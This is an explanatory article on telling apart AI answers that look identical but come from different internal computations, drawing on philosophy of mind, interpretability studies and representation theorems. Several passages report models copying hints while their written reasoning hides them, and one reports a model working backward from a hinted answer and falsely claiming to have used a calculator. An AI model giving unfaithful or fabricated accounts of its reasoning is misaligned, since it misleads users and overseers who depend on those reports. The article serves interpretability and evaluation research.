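# Telling apart identical AI answers that come from different internal computations

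## What does it mean for the same answer to have different reasons?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Programmers choose its general form, and an automatic training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network produces the right outputs on a large set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take text as input and predict the text that comes next. A network's mechanism for a given input is the chain of internal steps that leads to the output. Training mostly checks the outputs rather than the steps, so nobody knows in advance which mechanism a network will acquire. Two networks, or one network on two occasions, can reach the same answer by different mechanisms.

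Suppose someone asks a language model for 17 × 24, and the model multiplies correctly and answers 408. Another time, the model would have got the product wrong on its own, but the question ends by saying the answer is probably 408, and the model gives that answer after some plausible working. A grader who sees only the answers marks both correct.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a way to collect such cases. The experimenters found questions that a model answered wrongly, then asked them again with a final sentence that suggested the right answer and added "but I'm not sure." They kept a response only if the model now answered correctly and its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. For comparison, they collected correct answers that the model gave when simply told to solve the question step by step. The procedure shows that the hint made the difference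 in the selected cases, but not whether the model copied the suggested answer or worked toward it. Either way, the model took a shortcut, which is a route to the right answer that relies on a cue that happens to accompany it and fails when the cue is gone.

### Agreement on the test and agreement everywhere

Two systems that give the same answers to a thousand test questions may still differ on the next one, or they may be input-output equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every possible input. The test results would be the same in either case.

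An example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, which David Buller discusses in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, shows how far apart they are. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The natural guess is that it returns whatever it receives. Then it receives 6 and returns 126. The program was computing

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

all along, and for every n from 1 to 5 one of the brackets is zero, so the long product vanishes and only n is left. At 7 the output is 727. More testing helps only so far, because a formula with a thousand brackets would pass a thousand tests in the same way.

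Real networks seldom contain anything so contrived, but a shortcut has the same structure. A model that copies hints gives the same answer as a model that calculates when the question includes a correct hint, and a different answer when the hint is wrong or missing. This is the riskiest case for an evaluator, because good test results may not carry over to new inputs. It is also the case where a better-chosen question can still reveal the difference.

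In the second half of Flanagan's example, the program's last step is really + (2n − n) instead of + n. The machine now computes 2n as an intermediate step, but no input will ever produce a different answer, so behavioral tests cannot distinguish the two programs. Flanagan thought both descriptions should probably count as genuine explanations of the machine. Buller disagrees, arguing that they are rival hypotheses about which states the machine occupies, and that it does not occupy both sets.

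How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants. Systems that give the same answer to every input also fail on the same inputs, so Flanagan's tolerance does no harm when the goal is to predict answers. It becomes a problem when someone retrains the network, reuses a piece of it, or builds a monitor that reads its internal state, because all of these depend on the steps the network takes to reach an answer. And an evaluator can never confirm that two language models are equivalent by asking questions, only that they agree on the inputs tested, because there are far too many possible texts to try.

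### One sum by two routes

Two programs can reach the same sum by different steps. Suppose one computes (a + b) + c and the other computes a + (b + c). Given 3, 4 and 5, the first gets 7 and then 12, while the second gets 9 and then 12. Their sums agree for any three numbers. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr used these same three numbers to illustrate a property of addition that holds however a machine does the addition.

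The two programs' intermediate sums, a + b and b + c, are equal exactly when a = c. If each number is a whole number from 1 to 10, that is true of 100 of the 1,000 possible inputs. On an input like 3, 4, 3, both programs get 7 as their intermediate sum, so seeing it wouldn't show which order a program used, as it would on the other 900 inputs. A different kind of program could store all 1,000 answers in a table and have no intermediate sum.

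Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduced their method with a network that outputs x + y + z. They hypothesized that the network stores x + y at one internal location and z at another, then adds the two. They proposed to test this by replacing the value at the first location and observing the sum. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the same task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using numbers from 1 to 10. Its candidate algorithms include one for each pair that the model might add first, and one that adds all three numbers in a single step. So a trained network need not use either of two proposed orders of addition, and an evaluator who tests only those two may miss the right algorithm.

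### What there is to look at inside a network

A network runs in stages called layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The numbers that a layer's units compute for a given input are called activations. Researchers treat the activations of a layer with 500 units as the coordinates of a single point in a 500-dimensional space. That point is the input's representation at that layer. A hundred inputs produce a hundred points, and researchers can study which lie close together and which lie far apart.

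Most language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word. Components called attention heads move information from one position to another. To produce the sum after "3 + 4 + 5 =", the model needs attention heads to bring over information from the positions of the three digits. A circuit is a small set of components, such as a few attention heads in different layers, that carries out one task within the network.

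The last stage gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more probable. If "12" has a logit of 9 and "13" has a logit of 6, the gap of 3 makes "12" about 20 times as probable, because each extra point multiplies the odds by roughly 2.7. Two runs can both end in "12" with different gaps, so logits are more informative than the answer alone.

Some methods produce a detector, which gives each answer a score meant to be higher when, for example, the model copied a hint. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 would score the copied answer above the calculated one in nine out of ten random pairs. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC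 of 1.

These terms let us define an "intermediate value" inside a network, though doing so is difficult. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) distinguishes network states that only hold copies of the input digits, or a generic mixture of them, from states that hold a value the network has computed. This distinction is hard to draw for sums. If a layer holds copies of 3 and 4, an observer can fit a formula to the activations that gets 7 by adding them. In that case the addition happens in the observer's formula, and the network may never have used the 7.

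### Which routes to compare

An evaluator may want to know whether two models that both answer 12 to 3 + 4 + 5 add the numbers in the same order. Comparing the two networks is difficult because nothing connects the fortieth unit in one to the fortieth unit in the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that researchers usually treat the numbering of units as arbitrary. Their survey also warns that models can produce similar outputs from different representations, and different outputs from representations that look similar.

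When one model runs on two inputs, such as a question with and without a hint, its units line up automatically. But because the inputs differ, the activations would differ somewhat even if the method stayed the same. For example, a model that adds 3 + 4 + 5 and then 6 + 2 + 4 by the same procedure still handles different numbers along the way. The difficulty here is separating a change of method from a change of content.

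The remaining comparison is between how a model reached its answer and the reasoning it wrote out. Language models often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which a model received a problem involving a cosine, along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which the cosine came out as 0.8 and the result as 4. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backward from the hinted 4 to find the 0.8 that would justify it. The written steps may still have influenced the final answer, but they were not a calculation that a reader could follow from the problem to the result.

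It also matters which text counts as the report. Some models write long private reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in 0.0% of its answers.

### An older question, and how finely to ask it

Cognitive scientists faced this problem when they wrote programs that imitated human thought and had to decide what a successful imitation proved. Marr distinguished what a device computes, and why, from the representation and algorithm it uses, and both from the hardware. Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. As Dawson (2013) explains in *Mind Body World*, weakly equivalent systems compute the same input-output function, while strongly equivalent systems also use the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations.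 In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn gave the example of arithmetic. Computers add in binary with special-purpose operations, so a computer that gets the same sums as a pupil does not explain how the pupil did them.

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. In his thought experiment, programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. A simple machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks one, and prints its next line. The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers came up with every clever remark. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but none are his own, and a model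 that copies a hint is in a similar position.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to the argument, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, another reply to Block, denies that memorization alone could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through conversation. The size of the list is an obvious worry. A table for three numbers up to 10 needs 1,000 entries, but a ten-turn conversation with only 1,000 possible sentences at each turn has 10³⁰ versions. Block concedes that the list would be very large, but his argument requires only that it be finite.

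Block thinks only some internal differences matter. He also imagines Martians who behave just like people but whose minds work on different engineering principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So someone has to choose which differences in processing count for a given purpose.

Whether the two orders of addition count as equivalent depends on that choice. On Buller's definition, two procedures are strongly equivalent when they always give the same output, each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the steps between states match too. Suppose the state is the numbers still waiting to be added. From 3, 4, 5, one program moves to (7, 5) and the other to (3, 9). From 2, 5, 5, the first program again moves to (7, 5), but the other moves to (2, 10). The state (7, 5) would need two counterparts, so the procedures are not strongly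 equivalent. But if both programs keep their original inputs in memory, and that memory counts as part of the state, then every state has exactly one counterpart and the steps match. The two orders are then strongly equivalent under the definition, even though the programs perform the same additions as before.

Even the number of levels is a choice. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* lists four, while Marr's book has three. The extra level covers the point at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. At the coarsest level, both orders of addition and the table of stored sums count as the same because they all add. At the finest, two copies of a network count as different even if the only change is that the units within a layer were shuffled and their connections rewired to match. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model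 relied on a hint can work at a coarse level and ignore the order in which it adds, but predicting the effect of an edit to a particular layer requires a finer level.

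## Do networks that behave alike in fact compute differently?

The clearest evidence that networks can produce the same output for every input but compute it differently comes from networks small enough for a person to inspect every unit. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each made by its own small network, and picked the parents of the next generation. A program then altered the parents' networks at random, sometimes adding units or connections. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, and one lineage produced a picture of a skull. For the comparison, the researchers rewrote the evolved network as a regular stack of layers without changing its computation. They then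 gave an identical stack random weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. They trained this second network to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes all the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the center as input, and outputs that pixel's color. Drawing the skull means running the network once for every pixel. A hidden unit, one that lies between input and output, also produces one number per pixel. A researcher can color each pixel by that number to get a picture of everything the unit does. For example, a unit that responds only to distance from the vertical midline gives a picture with matching left and right halves. The skull likewise shows the network's whole behavior. Because the two skulls look the same,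 the networks are input-output equivalent for practical purposes.

The two networks' hidden pictures are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because many units in the layered version pass an earlier pattern along. The trained network's units form a patchwork of fine-grained shapes, many of which look nothing like a skull. Symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it.

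Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, varying one weight opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, varying a weight smears the picture and breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to show in the paper, but they published the full set.

One objection is that the trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that combine many units rather than in single units. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. They redrew the layers along the directions in which the activations vary most, and they moved all the weights at once in random directions, which favors no particular unit. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

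The comparison shows that networks can behave alike while using very different mechanisms, but not how often large models differ like this. Picbreeder's networks evolved through many generations of human choices, and nobody trains language models that way. Kumar and colleagues offer the skull as an analogy for language models, but their evidence about language models is a difference in answers, whereas the two skull networks produce matching outputs. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials. Given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. That suggests GPT-3 has separate routes for the same sum.

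Networks that compute the same function can respond differently to retraining. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the function y = |x|. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If r stands for that rule, a network can compute the function as k × (r(x) + r(−x)), with k = 1. Retraining it on positive inputs alone to make the slope 1.2 changes k, so the negative side becomes equally steep. Retraining the slope back to 1 restores both sides. A network trained from scratch usually has no such shared weight. Its units contribute to both sides in tangled combinations, and retraining it on positive inputs disturbs its outputs for negative ones.

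Lehman and Stanley repeated this cycle many times and measured the error on the side they had left out of the retraining. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less than the trained ones, and so did Picbreeder networks retrained on part of a picture. This advantage appears only when the new target fits the way the network is organized and the change is small enough that gradient descent doesn't break that organization. A new slope fits, for example, but a lopsided curve doesn't. In another experiment, they trained fresh networks to imitate the internal representations of the well-organized ones, and this also reduced forgetting. That makes it more likely that the representation itself causes the advantage, rather than some other peculiarity of Picbreeder.

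### The clock and the pizza

Ordinary training can also lead to different mechanisms. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and reported two algorithms. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where the constant w sets the spacing (30° on an ordinary clock).

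The clock algorithm adds the two angles, using the standard identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then gives each candidate answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct sum. The identities require the network to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which a transformer can do with attention.

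The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. By trigonometry, that midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only needs to determine which line the midpoint lies on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which requires only absolute values that are easy to build from ReLU units. The logit for c is then about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

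On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm computes 10 + 3 by adding these angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm averages the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) to get their midpoint, (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. Doubling that angle exactly would give 30°. The approximation with absolute values gives about 27°, and the nearest number is still 1.

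The sum 6 + 7 also comes to 1. The clock's logit for the right answer is 1 for both pairs. The pizza's is about 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the center. The pizza algorithm fails for numbers exactly opposite each other, because every such pair has its midpoint at the center. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 share that midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks largely make up for this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

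The researchers told the algorithms apart with two measurements. The first compares how a small change to each input number's representation affects a logit. In the pizza algorithm the two effects are the same, because only the midpoint matters, while in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one number depends on the other. This similarity was 99.37% in a network whose attention the researchers had fixed to be uniform, and 33.36% in one with normal attention. The second measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value indicates the pizza algorithm, because its extra factor is constant within such a group. The value was 0.17 for the network with uniform attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention.

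The second measurement uses only logits. The networks give the same answers but with different levels of confidence, so whether they "behave alike" depends on which outputs the evaluator records.

### One algorithm after all?

Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each unit responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together on a circle with a particular spacing, and groups from several circles overlap at the correct sum. When the researchers replaced units in trained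 networks with fitted waves of the predicted form, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. The researchers accept that clock and pizza circuits may be very different at a lower level. They compare this to a standard procedure for searching a graph, which is the same procedure whichever data structure holds the list of next steps.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally. They examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the inputs to units sharing a spacing lay on a filled disc, as pizza midpoints do, rather than on the rim of a circle. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. On a statistical measure of distance, the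 patterns for normal and uniform attention were about 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from the pattern for a design that receives the two numbers side by side.

Their own results still show a difference, and even the distance of 0.03 is statistically significant. On the similarity measure that Zhong and colleagues introduced, the two attention designs were 0.78 apart, while each was at least 1.24 from the side-by-side design. With normal attention, a few units also carried a clock-like term that depends on a + b. The evidence supports a shared geometry in the first layer better than it supports an identical computation.

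Researchers still describe these networks at several levels. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the algorithm as a majority vote among wave-like components. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still count the pizza algorithm as separate. They also found that the same wave-based algorithm can run on circuits of different sizes, depending on how training divides its adjustments among units. Standard training gave the equivalent of about 154 equally used units out of 256, and the modified training gave 254. The larger circuits kept working better after random deletions, while the smaller ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Equally accurate GPT-2 models can also differ in circuit size.

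As with the two orders of addition, how many algorithms there are depends on what an evaluator needs to predict. Predicting which sums a network will be least sure of requires knowing whether the pizza algorithm's extra factor is present. The size of the circuit matters more than the name of the algorithm for predicting the effect of deleting units.

### When the outputs are almost the same

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two language models can have dissimilar representations even when their next-word probabilities nearly match.

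Their theorem covers models that turn an input x into a final representation f(x) and hold a vector g(y) for each possible label or word y. The logit for y is f(x) · g(y), the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors extend in every direction of the space, then their final representations are linearly related, meaning each coordinate in one model is a weighted sum of the coordinates in the other.

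Two models can give nearly equal probabilities even when no linear transformation turns one model's final representations into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues proved this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another, p′. It is the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)) over all labels y, and they average it over inputs. They showed that for any positive number ε, however small, two such models exist with an average divergence of at most ε. The result requires only that there be more labels than dimensions.

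The reason is that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose two image classifiers both give a photo a 0.999 chance of showing a truck. One gives 0.0009 to "automobile" and 0.0001 to "horse", and the other reverses those two figures. The divergence is only about 0.002, even though "automobile" is nine times as likely as "horse" in one model and a ninth as likely in the other. That difference can reflect very different internal arrangements of the categories. If both small probabilities shrink tenfold, the divergence shrinks about tenfold too, but the two models' ratios still differ by just as much.

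The proof builds such a pair of models. Both models cluster inputs by label, but the second has the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain of the same top label without moving any cluster. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors sixfold cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations, which equals 1 when they are linearly related, stayed at 0.001 or below.

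Trained networks can show a similar shuffling. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55. These models show that networks can perform equally well with different representations. They are not a natural example of the near-zero divergence in the theorem, because the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

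Closeness in outputs does carry over to representations under a stricter measure. The log-likelihood variance distance compares the logarithms of the probabilities, after rescaling each label's values by how much they vary, so a disagreement over two very unlikely labels counts in full. If this distance between two models is at most ε, and certain technical conditions hold, then the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for 1,000 dimensions. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models weren't close enough for the bound to be informative. The result also covers only the final representation, which earlier layers could still compute differently.

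### Why hard tasks might force a match

The strongest case on the other side is Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026), whose central idea is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. They mainly want to explain why artificial networks come to resemble brains, but their theorems apply to any two networks of the right kind.

They distinguish two degrees of agreement between layers. Weak alignment means that weighted sums of one layer's values, plus constants, reproduce the other layer's values on every input in the task. Strong alignment means that each unit in one layer matches a single unit in the other, apart from a scaling factor. In general, weak alignment doesn't imply strong alignment. Suppose two units in network A have the values u and v, and two units in network B have the values u + v and u − v. Weighted sums convert one pair into the other, but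 neither unit in A is a scaled copy of a unit in B.

This changes when each unit applies ReLU, because ReLU puts a bend in the unit's output where its input is zero. A's outputs bend where u = 0 and where v = 0, while B's bend where u = −v and where u = v. The next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, which can't move a bend to different inputs, so its values bend in the same places unless the bends happen to cancel. So A and B can't also be weakly aligned at the next layer. Conversely, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units that produce the bends must match one to one.

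The argument applies only to units that the task uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if the task includes inputs on both sides of its bend and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi define a task's hardness at a given layer as the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can reach a given error. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 700 of them to be used, weak alignment at that layer and the next guarantees that at least 70% of the units match.

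Another theorem assumes a match only at the last layer. It requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates or cancels out others, so the layer's combined output determines what the separate units compute. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, the match extends back through each earlier layer, except in a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

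These theorems are compatible with the differences described above, because the share of units guaranteed to match is small when a layer is much wider than the task requires. The evolved skull network needed only 24 distinct patterns, and the trained network used far more, so the task evidently left the trained network a lot of freedom. In modular addition, Sager and colleagues' standard network reached 99.8% accuracy on new sums although about 84 of its 256 units were nearly unused.

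It is uncertain whether large language models are different. Yamins and Nayebi argue that predicting text is a very broad task and that larger models keep getting better at it, which suggests that the extra units do useful work. They also point out that the relevant comparison is with the width of a layer, not the total number of weights. But a larger model can improve while containing many redundant units. They leave measuring this redundancy to future experiments, such as removing units until performance drops.

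The starting condition is also hard to meet. Two language models would have to be weakly aligned at the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee this. Language models are especially prone to this problem because they give almost no probability to most words in most contexts. A version of the backward theorem covers approximate alignment, but the error can grow at every layer. If it doubled at each of ten layers of 1,000 units, the last-layer error would have to be below about 0.003 to guarantee anything about units that match with 90% accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated how fast the error grows in real designs. Training might also favor the rare exceptional weights, although they see no reason to expect it.

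In a transformer, the attention heads and the ordinary ReLU-like units each add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information between layers. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems give strong alignment inside both kinds of component but only weak alignment in the residual stream, so a test that compares two networks' residual streams coordinate by coordinate can miss a real match.

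Measurements on image networks offer partial support. Yamins and Nayebi cite earlier work on networks that started training from different random weights. These networks were close to linearly related just before each ReLU step and less so just after it. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the networks use ReLU's nonlinearity. The drop also suggests that the match was incomplete, because two units that differ only by a positive scaling factor still differ only by that factor after ReLU.

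Even a perfect match between two networks would not answer the evaluator's main question. Networks with matching units may rely on the same shortcut, if it was enough to solve their training task. The theorems are also about two networks given the same inputs, so they don't apply to a single model that copies a hint on one question and calculates the answer to the next.

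## Can changed questions or the model's written reasoning expose a shortcut?

An evaluator who suspects that a model copied a hint can ask the question again without the hint. If the model answers 408 to 17 × 24 when the question mentions 408, and 398 when it doesn't, the hint probably changed the answer. This is a counterfactual test, in which the evaluator changes only one feature of the input and checks whether the answer changes. It needs no access to the network's internals. Researchers who build more elaborate detectors also depend on this test to decide which answers in their test data count as shortcuts.

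### Questions that separate the cue from the answer

When a cue is part of the question itself and can't be deleted, an evaluator can instead write questions in which the cue points to the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a first sentence implies a second. In ordinary training data, a second sentence built entirely from words in the first usually does follow, so a model can do well just by matching words. The researchers wrote pairs for which word matching fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Models that did well on the standard test got most of these pairs wrong. Guessing would have got half of them right, so the models were making systematic errors in the direction that word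 matching predicts.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) applies the same idea to recent language models, using sentences nested inside other sentences. A reader can guess who chased whom in "The mouse the cat chased escaped" without working out the grammar, but has to rely on the grammar in "The cat the mouse chased escaped". A model that relies on plausibility should do worse on the second kind. At the benchmark's complexity level 6, letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 points for plausible ones, so reasoning made it less dependent on plausibility. For Gemini and DeepSeek, reasoning helped more with the plausible sentences. On hard questions at the same level, Claude without reasoning scored only 18.0% on plausible sentences and 15.6% on implausible ones, so most of those errors must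 have a cause other than reliance on plausibility.

### When the answer stays the same but the confidence moves

These tests check for wrong answers, but a cue can also influence a model without changing its answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, measured this with physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m², which three other versions change to 20, 40 and 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, correctly answers 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigns to that answer is lower by a factor of 2.8 when the area is 80 m² than when it is 10 m².

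The benchmark has 155 families of four problems like these. People who edit questions by hand can accidentally change the right answer. Here, a computer algebra program solves the governing equation and confirms that the irrelevant quantity doesn't appear in the solution. In a few families, the edit only restates a quantity in other units, and the program checks that the conversion is exact. The researchers called a family sensitive if an edit cut the probability of the correct answer to about 61% of its original value or less.

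Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families they scored, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32. Only 25 families affected both models. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers that nearly matched the answer. In one problem, the correct answer was 6.928 N·m, and mentioning a torque of 6.9 N·m on a separate system cut the probability of that answer by a factor of more than 20,000. In another, where the correct answer was 18 newtons, an irrelevant wall temperature of 18 °C cut its probability by a factor of ten.

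A model that only applied the right law would give the same probability each time, so these shifts show that the irrelevant number affected the computation, but not how. The model may have treated the number as a possible answer, or the number may only have made the model less certain. Mishra and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the model used the number as a step in its reasoning.

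The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from Qwen's activations at the end of a question whether the family would be sensitive. On families left out of its training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, while a classifier that used only Qwen's uncertainty about its next word reached 0.727. With 135 families, that difference could be chance, so the activations may reveal little that the output probabilities don't. The researchers also couldn't show that the probe works on an area of physics missing from its training data. Switching off four attention heads in one layer of Qwen removed the sensitivity on 20 families, and a single head was responsible for nearly all of the effect. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or a DeepSeek model.

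### What a counterfactual test leaves open

To expose a shortcut by changing the question, the tester has to guess which cue the model uses. If a model gets the answer from a problem's ID number, deleting a hint from the last sentence won't change the answer, because the ID number is still there. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence only about the cue the tester removed.

If the model gets the answer wrong without the cue, the cue mattered, but it may not have been the only cause. In the 17 × 24 example, the model might have narrowed the answer down to 398 or 408 by itself and used the hint to choose. This method would fail on different questions than copying would. Given a wrong hint of 500, a model that copies would answer 500, while one that chooses between its own candidates might ignore the hint.

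A correct answer without the hint is also ambiguous. A model that can multiply may still copy when someone offers the answer. Without the hint, it multiplies, gets 408 and passes the test, even though it copied the first time. A wrong hint is therefore a stricter test.

Chance can also make a model seem to rely on a shortcut, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model ignores hints and solves a certain problem half the time. If a tester runs it once with the hint and once without, half of its correct answers with the hint will be followed by a failure without it, and the tester will mistake them for shortcuts. The tester can avoid this mistake by asking many times in each condition and comparing the success rates.

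### Comparing an explanation with the computation

A model might mention the cue in its written reasoning without prompting, so the tester wouldn't have to guess it. Researchers can check whether this reasoning is reliable by tracing the model's computation and comparing the two. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024.

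The researchers use a tool called an attribution graph. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". For one prompt, the graph shows which features are active and how strongly each one promotes or suppresses other features and the final output. The researchers remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings. Because the substitute copies the original network imperfectly, they treat the graph as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

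For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same two routes.

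The explanation is partly right, because 6 + 9 does determine the last digit, but the graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that produced its circuits. Its explanations therefore need not match how it adds. The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the sum. A chain of thought, however, comes before the answer, and the model reads it while writing the answer, so the written steps can help produce the answer.

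The cosine problem from earlier, in which a model worked backward from a hint, comes from the same study. The model had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The researchers compared three cases:

- When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied.
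- When the problem contained the cosine and no hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, although the method could have missed one.
- When the problem contained the cosine and a hint that the answer was 4, features for the hinted 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to 4/5, and so to the "cosine" of 0.8.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem always arrived at the hinted answer. On the square root problem, the model always found 8 and reached the correct answer. For these two problems, changing the hint would have been enough to tell the two routes apart without access to the model's internals.

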